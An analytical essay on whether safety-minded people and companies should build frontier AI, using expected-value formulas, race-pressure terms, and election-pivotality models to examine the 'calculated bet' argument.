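# Building AI on a Small Chance of Deciding Its Course

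## The argument for building AI on a small chance of deciding its course

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, are trying to build advanced artificial intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some of their founders and employees work on these systems despite believing that they could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. One reason they give is that the technology is coming whatever they do, so it is better for careful people to help build it, even if those people will probably not decide how it turns out.

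Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make roughly this argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. They explain why a company that thinks AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history is building it, and call the decision a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier (the leading edge of what AI can do) than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. They also concede that they are making this bet in a bad situation, and that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure.

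Askell and colleagues do not estimate Anthropic's chance of making the difference, and the argument may not need a large one. If the whole future of humanity is at stake, a one-in-a-hundred chance of improving it looks like an excellent reason to try, and perhaps a one-in-a-million chance does too. Much of the disagreement over the argument is about whether this reasoning still holds as the chance shrinks.

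### The five premises

Call any company, state or person that starts or joins an AI development effort an entrant. The same reasoning covers someone who speeds an existing effort up. Written out in full, the case for entering has five premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not the entrant takes part.
2. The developer likely to lead in the entrant's absence would handle the technology worse than the entrant would.
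3. The entrant has some chance, possibly a small one, of being pivotal, which means that the outcome would have been different without it.
4. If the entrant is pivotal, the outcome is better for its having taken part.
5. Entry does not do more harm along the way than this chance of improvement is worth.

Premise 1 has a weak and a strong reading, which are easy to confuse. The weak reading is that somebody will build advanced AI some day. On the strong reading, somebody will build it at about the same time and in about the same way even if the entrant stays out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to have at least the weak reading in mind in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". But the weak reading is not enough to excuse an entrant that brings the date forward, because timing matters. In *Leaving Open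 Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that even a selfish person concerned only with the near term would probably do better if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrived at least a few years later and researchers used the delay to learn how to make it safe.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and one of the two lead authors on Claude's constitution, denies that the arrival of superintelligence is inevitable in any deep sense. Governments and companies could in principle agree to hold back until they understood the technology far better, and enforce that agreement. Premise 1 is therefore a forecast about what other people will choose, including people who are also reasoning from premise 1.

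The strongest defence of the strong reading comes from Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that July, he imagined that everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies. He expects progress would slow slightly, because the remaining developers would take up the investment and much of the talent and carry on with fewer staff who worry about the danger. Karnofsky would like AI to move more slowly, other things being equal, but he thinks this mass departure would be bad on balance.

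That is a judgement about rivals' motives, and Karnofsky has no experiment to support it. He is also not disinterested, because his wife cofounded Anthropic and is its president, which gives him a large financial stake in it. His concession matters too. If progress would slow at all when the careful people left, then their presence speeds it up, and premise 5 has to account for that harm.

Premise 2 compares developers as they are now, while premise 4 is about how the entrant will behave when its choices count. By then, a company with better intentions than its rivals may also have investors to satisfy and customers to keep. Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission, since it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm on the whole, but is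 wary of any account in which it does that good through acts that would cripple it commercially. Taken together, these views make premise 4 seem most likely to hold for good deeds that cost the company little money.

### Expected value, baseline risk and being pivotal

People usually weigh a small chance of a great benefit against a more likely loss by using expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Staying dry with free hands is worth 10 to the walker, staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0.

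- Taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leaving it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

Taking the umbrella is therefore the better choice. Now suppose the walker minds rain less, so that the three outcomes are worth 8, 4 and 2. The order of preference and the forecast are the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, at 4.4 against 4. The right choice depends on how much better some outcomes are than others, not just on their ranking. People disagree enormously about this in the case of AI. Someone who counts all the generations who might ever live will put a far higher value on avoiding extinction than someone who counts only people alive today.

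The probabilities need as much care as the values. Baseline risk is the chance of catastrophe if the entrant stays out. Estimates of the danger from AI are often high. Carlsmith puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and Karnofsky told Wiblin that he sees roughly even odds of things going well if the world stays as reckless as it is. (These are not baseline risks for Anthropic, since both men describe a world that includes it.) A high baseline risk leaves room for improvement, but it does not give any particular entrant much chance of bringing that improvement about. If a town has a 30 per cent chance of flooding, a volunteer who brings one sandbag may still have almost no chance of preventing the flood.

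The volunteer needs to know the chance of being pivotal, as a voter is when one vote decides an election. A pivotal company may cause a catastrophe as well as avert one. Suppose that, out of a hundred equally likely futures, a company's entry would avert a catastrophe in three and cause a catastrophe in two others. The company then has a 5 per cent chance of being pivotal but lowers the risk by only one percentage point, so a founder who quotes the 5 per cent has skipped premise 4.

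The term "pivotal act", as writers on AI use it, is narrower and more drastic than "pivotal" in premise 3. *"Pivotal act" intentions*, an essay critical of the idea, describes one version, in which a team whose AI reliably does what its makers intend uses it to shut down every other project to build artificial general intelligence, by force if not by violence. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent is welcome but does not count as a pivotal act. An entrant can be pivotal in the sense of premise 3 without performing a pivotal act. For example, it might publish a safety technique that a rival adopts, and the rival's system might have failed without it.

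Most of the routes defenders describe are undramatic in this way. Karnofsky lists three, none of which obviously requires the company to win. A frontier company can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can attract recruits by behaving responsibly, and so push competitors to do the same. And it can tell the world what the most powerful models can do.

Anthropic's plan does seem to require it to be near the front of AI development, and *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why its founders thought so. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic also argued that if large models are very dangerous, producing convincing evidence of the danger would require large models. On this account, the company's chance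 of mattering depends on how hard the safety problem is. If the problem is easy, Anthropic's work will make little difference. If it is hard but soluble, finding and spreading safe methods could matter a great deal. If it is essentially insoluble, all Anthropic could usefully do is prove that and raise the alarm, which would be an odd role for a company that depends on selling AI.

The worry about betting on small chances is much older than AI. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that people should wager on God's existence because believers could gain eternal happiness and risk only a finite loss. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* compares the bet to a lottery ticket with an infinite prize, which is worth buying no matter how small the chance of winning. In a modern variant called Pascal's mugging, a stranger talks someone into a sure loss by promising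 a vast reward that is very unlikely to materialize.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* repeats a standard reply to Pascal, that many religions make the same offer, so the wager gives no reason to back one god over another. A similar reply applies to building AI, which may have a small chance of saving the world but also a small chance of doing the opposite, and large stakes make both matter more.

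### What people mean by a race

People call AI development a race because several developers are trying to reach the same goal and each expects an advantage from reaching it early. Anthropic warned in 2023 that fast progress might set off competitive races in which companies or nations deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. This would happen through race pressure, meaning that each competitor gives the others more incentive to hurry and cut safety work.

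The race to build AI is often described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by going fast whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all went slowly. On this view, a developer who joins the race to keep up adds to the problem, and the remedy is an agreement to slow down.

Karnofsky strongly rejects the picture. He accepts its moral reasoning in cases it fits, such as littering, but thinks too many people in AI do not want to slow down at all. Some do not believe in the risks, and he suspects that a few would happily take a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world for a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business in history. He says Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out. In his view, Anthropic is no more betraying a partner by continuing to build AI than someone in the wilderness who fights back against tigers.

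Karnofsky may well be right that the other companies are determined to win, but he could still be wrong about the pressure, because a determined company might take an extra month over testing if it had one fewer rival close behind. Wiblin asked him whether the remaining companies would slow down at all if one of perhaps five leaders were gone. Karnofsky answered that progress would slow, mostly because fewer people would be working on it, which leaves the effect on the other companies' haste largely unexamined. If rivals race at full speed whatever happens, premise 1 holds in its strong form and entry does little extra harm. If they respond to one another, premises 1 and 5 are both weaker.

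### Founders, employees and governments

Founders use the argument to explain why a new company should exist. In a 2015 email included in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk, arguing that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was founded on the theory that its existence could lower the overall risk from AI.

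Governments reason the same way, but about a hostile state rather than a careless company. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, grew partly out of fear that Germany would have one first. Today, Amodei argues against pausing AI partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it before democracies do.

Starting an AI effort adds a competitor, whereas accelerating an existing one raises the pace without changing the number of competitors. Acceleration needs its own defence, because a company could accept every reason for being in the race and still choose to stay a step behind the leader. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can pull the others towards better practice more strongly, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

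An individual employee mostly adds to work that will go on without them, so they have a smaller chance than the company of deciding AI's course, and they usually do less harm. Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, gives a candid version of the employee's case. He does not think the medical or economic benefits of superintelligence justify the present risk for anyone, including Anthropic. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build it is that someone else may do so instead, and he notes that people who simply want to be part of the action can use the same justification as an excuse.

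He then separates two questions that people tend to conflate: whether Anthropic is good for the world, and whether his working there is. He says that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so working for a harmful company does harm. But he sees exceptions. He knows safety researchers at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he believes they are right to be there. Taking a job at Anthropic also has downsides that a founder's calculation would miss. Salary and shares can bias a person's judgement, outsiders may see the job as an endorsement, and Anthropic already employs so much of the AI safety field's talent that each new hire makes the field more dependent on one company.

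He is in favour of Anthropic itself, though with less confidence than he would like. He feels worse when he pictures the AI landscape without the company than with it. But he adds that a fair comparison also requires trying to imagine what all of its current staff would be doing instead.

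## How the expected value of entering is calculated

Comparing a world with the entrant to one without it requires three numbers. All three are guesses, but writing them down makes it easier to see which one the case for entering depends on.

- q is the chance that the entrant turns out to be pivotal.
- d is the cut in the risk of catastrophe if it does.
- a is the rise in the risk if it does not, and merely adds race pressure.

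Suppose the baseline risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent and a company has a 5 per cent chance of being pivotal. Its entry cuts the risk by 10 percentage points to 20 per cent if it is pivotal, and raises it by 0.3 points to 30.3 per cent if it is not. The average risk after entry is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 30.3, or just under 29.8 per cent, so entering makes a catastrophe slightly less likely.

The improvement would be the same with a baseline of 20 or 60 per cent, because both possibilities start from the same place. The net change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, N, therefore needs only the three numbers:

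N = q·d − (1 − q)·a

Here N is 0.5 − 0.285, or about +0.22 percentage points. Entering is worthwhile if N·V is greater than C, where V is the value of avoiding the catastrophe and C is the total of all other downsides of entering, in the same units.

The formula counts the harm from a catastrophe brought on by the company's race pressure in a, even though the company has changed the outcome in that case too. It uses q only for the chance that the company gets to steer events. Because the company may steer badly, d is an average over its good and bad decisions. The company in the earlier example averts a catastrophe in three futures out of a hundred and causes one in two others. Its q is 5 per cent and its d is 20 points, because entry cuts the number of catastrophes in those five futures from three to two.

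The estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) help show how large d might be. They put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent in a world with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75 per cent in a world that makes almost no dedicated effort. Most of that 68-point gap depends on political will, which one company cannot supply, so a d of 10 points is generous for a single entrant.

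### How little harm it takes to cancel the benefit

The company in the example gains 0.5 points from its chance of being pivotal. It does harm in the other 95 per cent of cases, so N is zero when a is 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53 points. If a is 0.8, N falls to −0.26 and entering makes a catastrophe more likely.

In general, the break-even value of a is q·d ÷ (1 − q). A harm one-nineteenth the size of the benefit cancels it at a 5 per cent chance of being pivotal, and one ninety-ninth the size does so at a 1 per cent chance, or a tenth of a percentage point in the example. A founder who says that the chance of success is small but worth taking is therefore also implying that the company adds very little race pressure.

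That claim is hard to check. Nobody can measure the risk from AI to within a tenth of a point, and estimates of *q* are not much better, whether they come from historical comparisons or from counting the serious competitors. There are also reasons to expect *a* to be above zero. For example, in the economic model of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

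### Why larger stakes do not settle the question

Small uncertainties of this kind matter even with the whole future at stake, because V multiplies the harm as well as the help. Suppose the other costs of entering, C, come to 5 units. The table gives the net value of entering, N·V − C, for the two levels of race pressure.

| Value at stake (V) | Net value if a = 0.3 | Net value if a = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
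| 1,000 | −2.85 | −7.6 |
| 10,000 | +16.5 | −31 |
| 1,000,000 | +2,145 | −2,605 |

When race pressure is low, raising the stakes (V) can make entering worthwhile despite the money and effort it takes. But if race pressure is high enough to make N negative, raising V only makes entering worse.

Larger stakes can remove a justification for entering that would otherwise have worked, so someone who believes the stakes are enormous should give less weight to commercial benefits. Suppose a company expects its products to be worth 20 units more than they cost, so that C is −20. If a is 0.8 and V is 1,000, this gain outweighs the expected harm of 2.6 units. If V is 10,000, the expected harm rises to 26 units and exceeds the gain.

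The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is closely associated with the appeal to astronomical stakes, proposed a rule that fits this result. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he argued that utilitarians who add up the welfare of everyone who might ever live should put reducing existential risk above everything else. His rule of thumb was to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A founder who follows it has to ask whether N is positive, and the size of the future does not help answer that. Forethought rejects the rule because other ways of improving the long-term future may be worth as much. An entrant could claim to offer one of those too, but it would face the same problem, because it would have to subtract the chance of making the future worse.

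The cancellation assumes that V is the same whether the company helps or harms. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had difficulty with this assumption in a cost-effectiveness model it introduced in 2023. In the model, a project to reduce extinction risk can do nothing, prevent an extinction or cause one. When the researchers allowed for a long future, the average of 150,000 simulated runs was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and it became stable only with billions of runs. They also warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would have spread fastest through space, the projects' expected value might be massively negative.

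Entering can lose value in expectation even when N, the change in the odds, is positive on average. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, V is 1,000 and entering improves the odds by 0.5 points, a gain of 5 units. In the other, V is 100,000 and entering worsens the odds by 0.1 points, a loss of 100 units. N averages +0.2 points, yet entering loses 47.5 units in expectation. If both effects were reversed, entering would gain 47.5 units despite a negative average N, so a company could still be worth starting. But its founders would need some reason to think it improves the odds where the most is at stake, and large stakes alone are not such a reason.

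### Influence without winning

So far q has been a single number, but a company can be pivotal in several ways, each with its own probability and effect. Suppose a company has:

- a 1 per cent chance of building the first superhuman system, which would cut the risk by 20 points;
- a 10 per cent chance of publishing a safety technique that the winner uses and would otherwise have lacked, which would cut it by 2 points;
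- a 5 per cent chance of securing a regulation that would otherwise have failed, which would also cut it by 2 points.

These contribute 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 points. Together they make the same 0.5 as in the running example, and more than half of it comes from futures in which somebody else wins. (Simple addition works only if the routes do not overlap. A company that wins the race using its own technique should not count the same reduction twice.)

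80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice organisation, gives a real example of influence over industry norms. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety commitments tied to how capable its models become. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about a year, and Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced them, according to 80,000 Hours. This is decent evidence that companies copy one another, but the influence counts towards N only if the frameworks reduce the risk and the two rivals probably wouldn't have written something similar anyway.

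A company that does not need to win can also keep the value of a low. If the company above gives up on building the first superhuman system and keeps only its 15 per cent chance of mattering through research or regulation, it gains 0.3 points instead of 0.5. If hanging back also reduces a to 0.1, N is 0.3 − 0.085, or +0.215, the same as in the running example. Karnofsky defends something like this in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), arguing that a careful company can have little effect on the speed of AI development if it never releases anything more advanced than its competitors already have. But 80,000 Hours thinks that most of the good a frontier company can do requires being at the cutting edge, or at least works better from there. If so, hanging back will also reduce the company's influence.

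### Speeding up an existing effort

Karnofsky also thinks a lead is very valuable, because a company several months ahead could spend that time having AI systems do huge amounts of safety research. In the formula, a bigger lead raises q, and perhaps d too. It also raises a, if rivals notice and hurry to catch up.

A company deciding whether to accelerate should compare N at the faster pace with N at its present pace. Suppose that accelerating would raise q from 5 to 8 per cent and a from 0.3 to 0.7 points. N would then be 0.8 − 0.644, or about +0.16. The company would still do more good than harm, but less good than at its present pace. If a rose only to 0.6, N would be about +0.25, and accelerating would be the better choice.

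Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, applies similar reasoning to states. He argues against the United States racing to build AI powerful enough to give it lasting dominance over China. Such a project may seem worthwhile on its own but do net harm once China responds, he argues, and a race can leave both countries worse off even if one gains power relative to the other. He also doubts that such dominance is achievable soon. If he is right, racing would raise q by much less than the United States hoped, and would still raise a.

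### Shorter timelines as a separate harm

Even if no rival reacts, a new or faster company brings dangerous systems closer. That harm occurs whether or not the company turns out to be pivotal, so it needs its own term, which can be called s:

N = q·d − (1 − q)·a − s

If each extra year of preparation would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, a company that brings advanced AI forward by one month adds about 0.17 points of risk. In the running example, with a at 0.3, that would reduce N from +0.22 to about +0.05. Bringing advanced AI forward by six weeks would make N negative.

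Some researchers would put a much higher value on the extra time. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. It also wants to spread power across more companies and countries, so its members do not seem to think that having more developers is the main problem.

On the other side, 80,000 Hours points out that computing power may keep growing while AI research is held back, so progress could be faster and more dangerous when it resumes. This problem, known as hardware overhang, would make s smaller than it looks, and possibly negative.

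Bostrom has since made a more direct case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a safe superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. If the choice were between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, so x would have to be below about 97 per cent.

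The result is startling, but it depends heavily on ruling out a delay. When Bostrom lets people wait for safety research to reduce the danger, the best delay is often a few years, and longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He also finds that launching immediately would not always be right even if life after superintelligence were 10,000 times better than life now, because the decision would then depend mainly on the chance of reaching that life at all.

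In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A founder who relies on astronomical stakes has a further reason not to borrow the paper's argument, because those stakes come almost entirely from people who do not exist yet, and Bostrom leaves them out. He notes that his earlier work did count them and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. Anyone who counts future generations to make V enormous must also count them when estimating the harm of losing a month of preparation.

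### What the same people and money could do elsewhere

A positive N does not justify entering if the founders could have done more good in another way. The value of the best alternative they gave up is the opportunity cost. For an AI company it might be what the same researchers would have achieved at a university, a non-profit or a government institute.

If the people starting the company could also reduce the risk of catastrophe outside it, that reduction should be compared with N, not included in C. Suppose they would have lowered the risk by 0.3 points outside the company. If N is +0.22, starting the company leaves the risk 0.08 points higher than it would otherwise have been. The value of those lost points grows with V, just as the company's benefit does, so a larger V can never make the company the better choice.

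Most of the opportunity cost is probably the work that an AI company's staff could have done elsewhere. Most commercial investors who put billions into such a company would not otherwise have funded safety research. Safety researchers are scarcer than money, and Carlsmith lists their concentration at Anthropic among the arguments that the company may be doing net harm.

80,000 Hours says there are many more good places to work on AI risk outside the companies than there used to be. But it also thinks researchers inside can often do better work, because they have stronger models, more computing power and well-informed colleagues. Safety research outside the companies, such as at a university, could also backfire by speeding up the whole field. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is widely regarded as a safety technique, but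 80,000 Hours notes that it has arguably had this effect by making models more useful.

### Why an employee needs a different calculation

Most of the race pressure exists whether or not a particular employee joins. The expected value of joining therefore depends on the difference one more person makes to the company, plus any good or harm specific to the job.

If a company has an N of −0.26 points, a safety researcher who makes the whole company a thousandth more effective at whatever it does adds 0.00026 points of risk. If the researcher's own work lowers the risk by 0.001 points, joining still does good on balance, even though the company should not exist. Conversely, an engineer who joins a company with a positive N and mostly helps build larger models may do more harm by shortening timelines than good by making the company more successful.

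The type of job therefore matters a great deal. 80,000 Hours thinks the vast majority of roles at frontier companies speed up AI, including many in marketing and fundraising, and that building larger models probably speeds it up most. It sees a better case for jobs in safety research, security and company safety policy.

80,000 Hours does not find the argument from replaceability very strong. The argument is that none of this matters, because the company would simply hire somebody else. But a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and high salaries are a sign that talent is scarce, so an extra candidate probably increases the amount of work that gets done. To the extent that the argument succeeds, it also applies to useful jobs. An easily replaced safety researcher should claim credit only for the difference between their own work and what the next candidate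 would have done.

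## Estimating the chance that one actor decides the outcome

This report has so far assumed a value for q, the chance that an entrant is pivotal. As with the volunteer and the sandbag, a high baseline risk does not make q large. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, illustrates this with a story. God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by says this sounds like Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be, because there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone goes to hell. But the passer-by would be paying for the tiny chance that the stranger controls the coin.

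A reader replied that people who cite the high risk from AI are usually discussing what governments should do. Thornley accepted that a government can probably do something about a large risk, but thought it far too doubtful to assume the same of one person. A company is between the two, since it has more resources than a person but can't make laws for its rivals.

Thornley does not think one person's chance is tiny, because the outcome is still open and almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This is thin evidence, because if each person in a chain of four has a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next, the message gets through once in 100 million attempts, and the president still has to do something that matters. Those odds are far better than the stranger's, but they are not high. Another reader raised the familiar objection that the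 same person might cause a catastrophe instead. The reader added that many people in AI safety believe some respected projects increase the danger but disagree about which ones.

### The chance that one vote decides an election

Voting is the best-studied case of a small chance of deciding something large. Suppose a million other people are choosing between two candidates, so that one more vote matters only if they tie. A traditional model treats each vote as an independent toss of a coin that lands in the favourite's favour with probability r. For N other voters, the chance of a tie is:

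P(tie) = C(N, N/2) × r^(N/2) × (1 − r)^(N/2)

Here C(N, N/2) is the number of ways to pick half of the voters. The table gives the result for two values of r, and for a voter who isn't sure how the electorate leans.

| What the voter assumes about the others | Chance of a tie |
|---|---:|
| Each is exactly 50/50 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Each is exactly 51/49 | about 1 in 10^90 |
| The favourite's share is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent | 1 in 100,000 |

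The second figure is so small because independent tosses largely cancel out. The favourite's total will almost certainly be within a couple of thousand votes of 510,000, and a tie is 10,000 votes away. In the third case there are about 100,000 equally likely totals, and one of them is a tie. In general, the chance of a tie is the probability density of the vote share at one half (10 in this example) divided by N.

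Nobody knows before an election that each voter's odds are exactly 51/49, and even slight doubt about this greatly changes the estimated chance of a tie. A voter who gives the second row a 99 per cent chance of being right and the third row 1 per cent should put the chance of a tie at 1 in 10 million. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calls people who assign ridiculously small chances to a decisive vote "the p = 10^-90 crowd".

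The philosopher Jason Brennan put the chance of deciding an American presidential election at about 1 in 10^2,659 by treating each vote as the toss of a coin weighted 50.5 to 49.5. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, points out that this model makes an underdog victory practically impossible, which is absurd in a close race. Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, replies with the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where one vote in one province decided control of the upper house in a state with nearly 2.5 million voters.

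Ord also found a minimum for the chance of a tie without choosing a detailed model. He assumes only that the probabilities of the possible vote shares have a single peak. On at least one side of the halfway mark, outcomes then never become less likely as the share approaches a half. The outcomes on that side have a total probability of at least p, the underdog's chance of winning. If there are N voters, that side has N/2 outcomes, and a tie is at least as likely as any of them, so its probability is at least 2p/N. For a million voters and an underdog with a 10 per cent chance, that is 1 in 5 million. Barnett also assumes that a favourite who loses comes within ten percentage points at least half the time, which raises the minimum to 1 in a million. Liron and Enoch criticise Barnett's argument on other grounds but do not dispute this step.

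### Estimates for real elections

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference*, used 10,000 simulations built from state polls to estimate the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that its electoral votes would be needed by the chance that the state would be tied if they were. The average voter's chance was 1 in 60 million. It was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and closer to 1 in a billion in safe states such as New York.

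The choice of model hardly mattered in close states such as Ohio, but it mattered a great deal in lopsided ones. For Washington DC, a normal bell curve gave a chance of 5 in 10^85, while a curve that gives more weight to surprising results gave 2 in 10^12.

Forecasters can disagree even when they have good polls. In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Eric Neyman put the chance that one Pennsylvania vote would be decisive at 1 in 3 million. A reader estimated 1 in 874,000 in the week before polling day, and Neyman said that a fresh calculation at that point had given about 1 in a million. The figure changed by a factor of three even though the election had fixed rules, frequent polls and a long record of earlier results, and forecasters have nothing comparable for AI.

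### How the lesson applies to safety work

The election formula carries over in one way. An actor's chance of being decisive is roughly its contribution multiplied by the probability density at the point where the outcome changes. Suppose researchers will do 1,000 units of safety work, and the amount needed to avoid a catastrophe is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2,000 units. Without any further work, the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent. A company that adds 10 units has a 10 in 2,000 chance, or 0.5 per cent, of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

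Now suppose the problem is either easy, needing fewer than 500 units, or extremely hard, needing more than 5,000, and that the two are equally likely. The baseline risk is still 50 per cent, but an extra 10 units of work can't change the outcome.

Ord assumes a single peak, which would rule out the second case. He thinks it very implausible that, before an election, someone would expect a landslide one way or the other and give almost no chance to anything in between. That pattern is harder to dismiss for AI. Anthropic's founders, as described earlier, treat an easy problem, a hard but soluble one and an insoluble one as all possible. The more probability they give to the two extremes, the less likely their research is to make the difference.

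### The chance of winning a contest

A company might also be pivotal by building the most powerful system first. Economists model races of this kind with a contest function, which turns each contestant's effort into a probability of winning, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain. In the simplest version, associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, the chance of winning is the contestant's share of the total effort. A more general version raises each effort, x, to a power, m:

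chance of winning = x^m ÷ (the sum of every contestant's x^m)

Suppose a company puts in 10 units of effort and each of three rivals puts in 30. If m is 1, the company has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Its chance falls to 3.6 per cent if m is 2, because a larger effort then counts for more, and rises to 16 per cent if m is 0.5. Jia and colleagues show that economists can derive this family of functions in four different ways, which is a good theoretical reason to use it, but the derivations do not establish the value of m for AI.

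Recent models of AI races have the same problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses a logistic function, in which a developer's chance of winning depends on its lead relative to the uncertainty about the technology. In the standard form, a lead of one unit gives a 73 per cent chance against a single rival if the uncertainty is also one unit, and 52.5 per cent if it is ten. With almost no uncertainty, a developer with even the smallest lead is certain to win, and a small company well behind the leader has no chance, for the same reason that the 51/49 election never ties.

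*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a contest between three labs, and sets how sensitive the contest is to their arrival dates so that the labs put half of their computing power into research. This is a reasonable way to study incentives, but it would be a mistake to take a company's chance of winning from the model, whose numbers, as Gan says plainly, describe a scenario.

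Even if a company knew its chance of winning, that figure would overstate its chance of being pivotal. Suppose a careful company puts in 30 units of effort, two careless ones put in 35 each, and m is 1. A second careful company then enters with 10 units. Its chance of winning is 10 in 110, or 9.1 per cent. But the chance that some careful company wins rises from 30 per cent to 40 in 110, or 36.4 per cent. The gain is only 6.4 points because the other careful company would have won in some of the cases where the new one wins. The gain would be smaller still if the careless companies responded by putting in more effort.

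### From one person to the outcome

An employee's chance of deciding how AI turns out is the product of several chances, much as a voter's chance of deciding a national election is the chance of tipping their state times the chance that the state tips the country. Suppose a researcher has a 1 in 50 chance of changing what their team produces. If that happens, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the team's work changes what the company does, and then a 1 in 100 chance that the company's choice changes how AI turns out. Multiplied together, these give the researcher a 1 in 100,000 chance.

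Each step's chance has to be estimated assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Gelman and colleagues did this for elections by estimating the chance of a tie in a state only from the simulations in which that state's electoral votes were needed. For example, a safety team might persuade its company easily when the company is comfortably ahead, but hardly ever when a rival is close behind and the decision matters most. Multiplying the team's usual success rate by the chance of a close race would then give too high an answer.

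Errors also multiply. If each of the researcher's three estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 2.7 million. It would reach either end only if all three estimates were wrong in the same direction, but someone who overrates their own work may well overrate their employer too.

Larger organisations are more likely to matter but harder for one person to influence. Gelman and colleagues estimated an 18 per cent chance that California's 55 electoral votes would be needed to win the election, but only a 1 in 100 million chance of a tied vote in the state if they were needed. For New Hampshire, a much smaller state, they estimated less than a 1 per cent chance that its electoral votes would be needed, but a 1 in 70,000 chance of a tie in that case. A single vote was therefore much more likely to decide the election in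 New Hampshire than in California. A safety researcher choosing between a leading AI company and a smaller one faces a similar trade-off, though nobody has figures for it.

### Gradual influence

A vote can matter without breaking a tie. Gelman notes that it also adds to the national popular vote, which can affect whether people think the winner has a mandate. A reader of Neyman's post commented that parties look at the margin when they choose future candidates and policies. On this view, a voter has an almost certain small effect as well as a tiny chance of a large one.

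AI companies can also have gradual influence, for example by making a safety practice slightly more common. In an expected-value calculation, a certain cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe is worth the same as a 1 per cent chance of a 10-point cut. Gradual influence is easier to believe in because outsiders can check whether rivals have adopted the practice. But the company still has only a small chance of deciding the outcome. If it lowers the risk from 30 to 29.9 per cent, it averts the catastrophe in one future out of a thousand and doesn't change whether it happens in the other 999.

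The harms can be gradual too. Each extra engineer and each new model may add a little pressure to race, and this effect is probably at least as certain as the spread of good habits.

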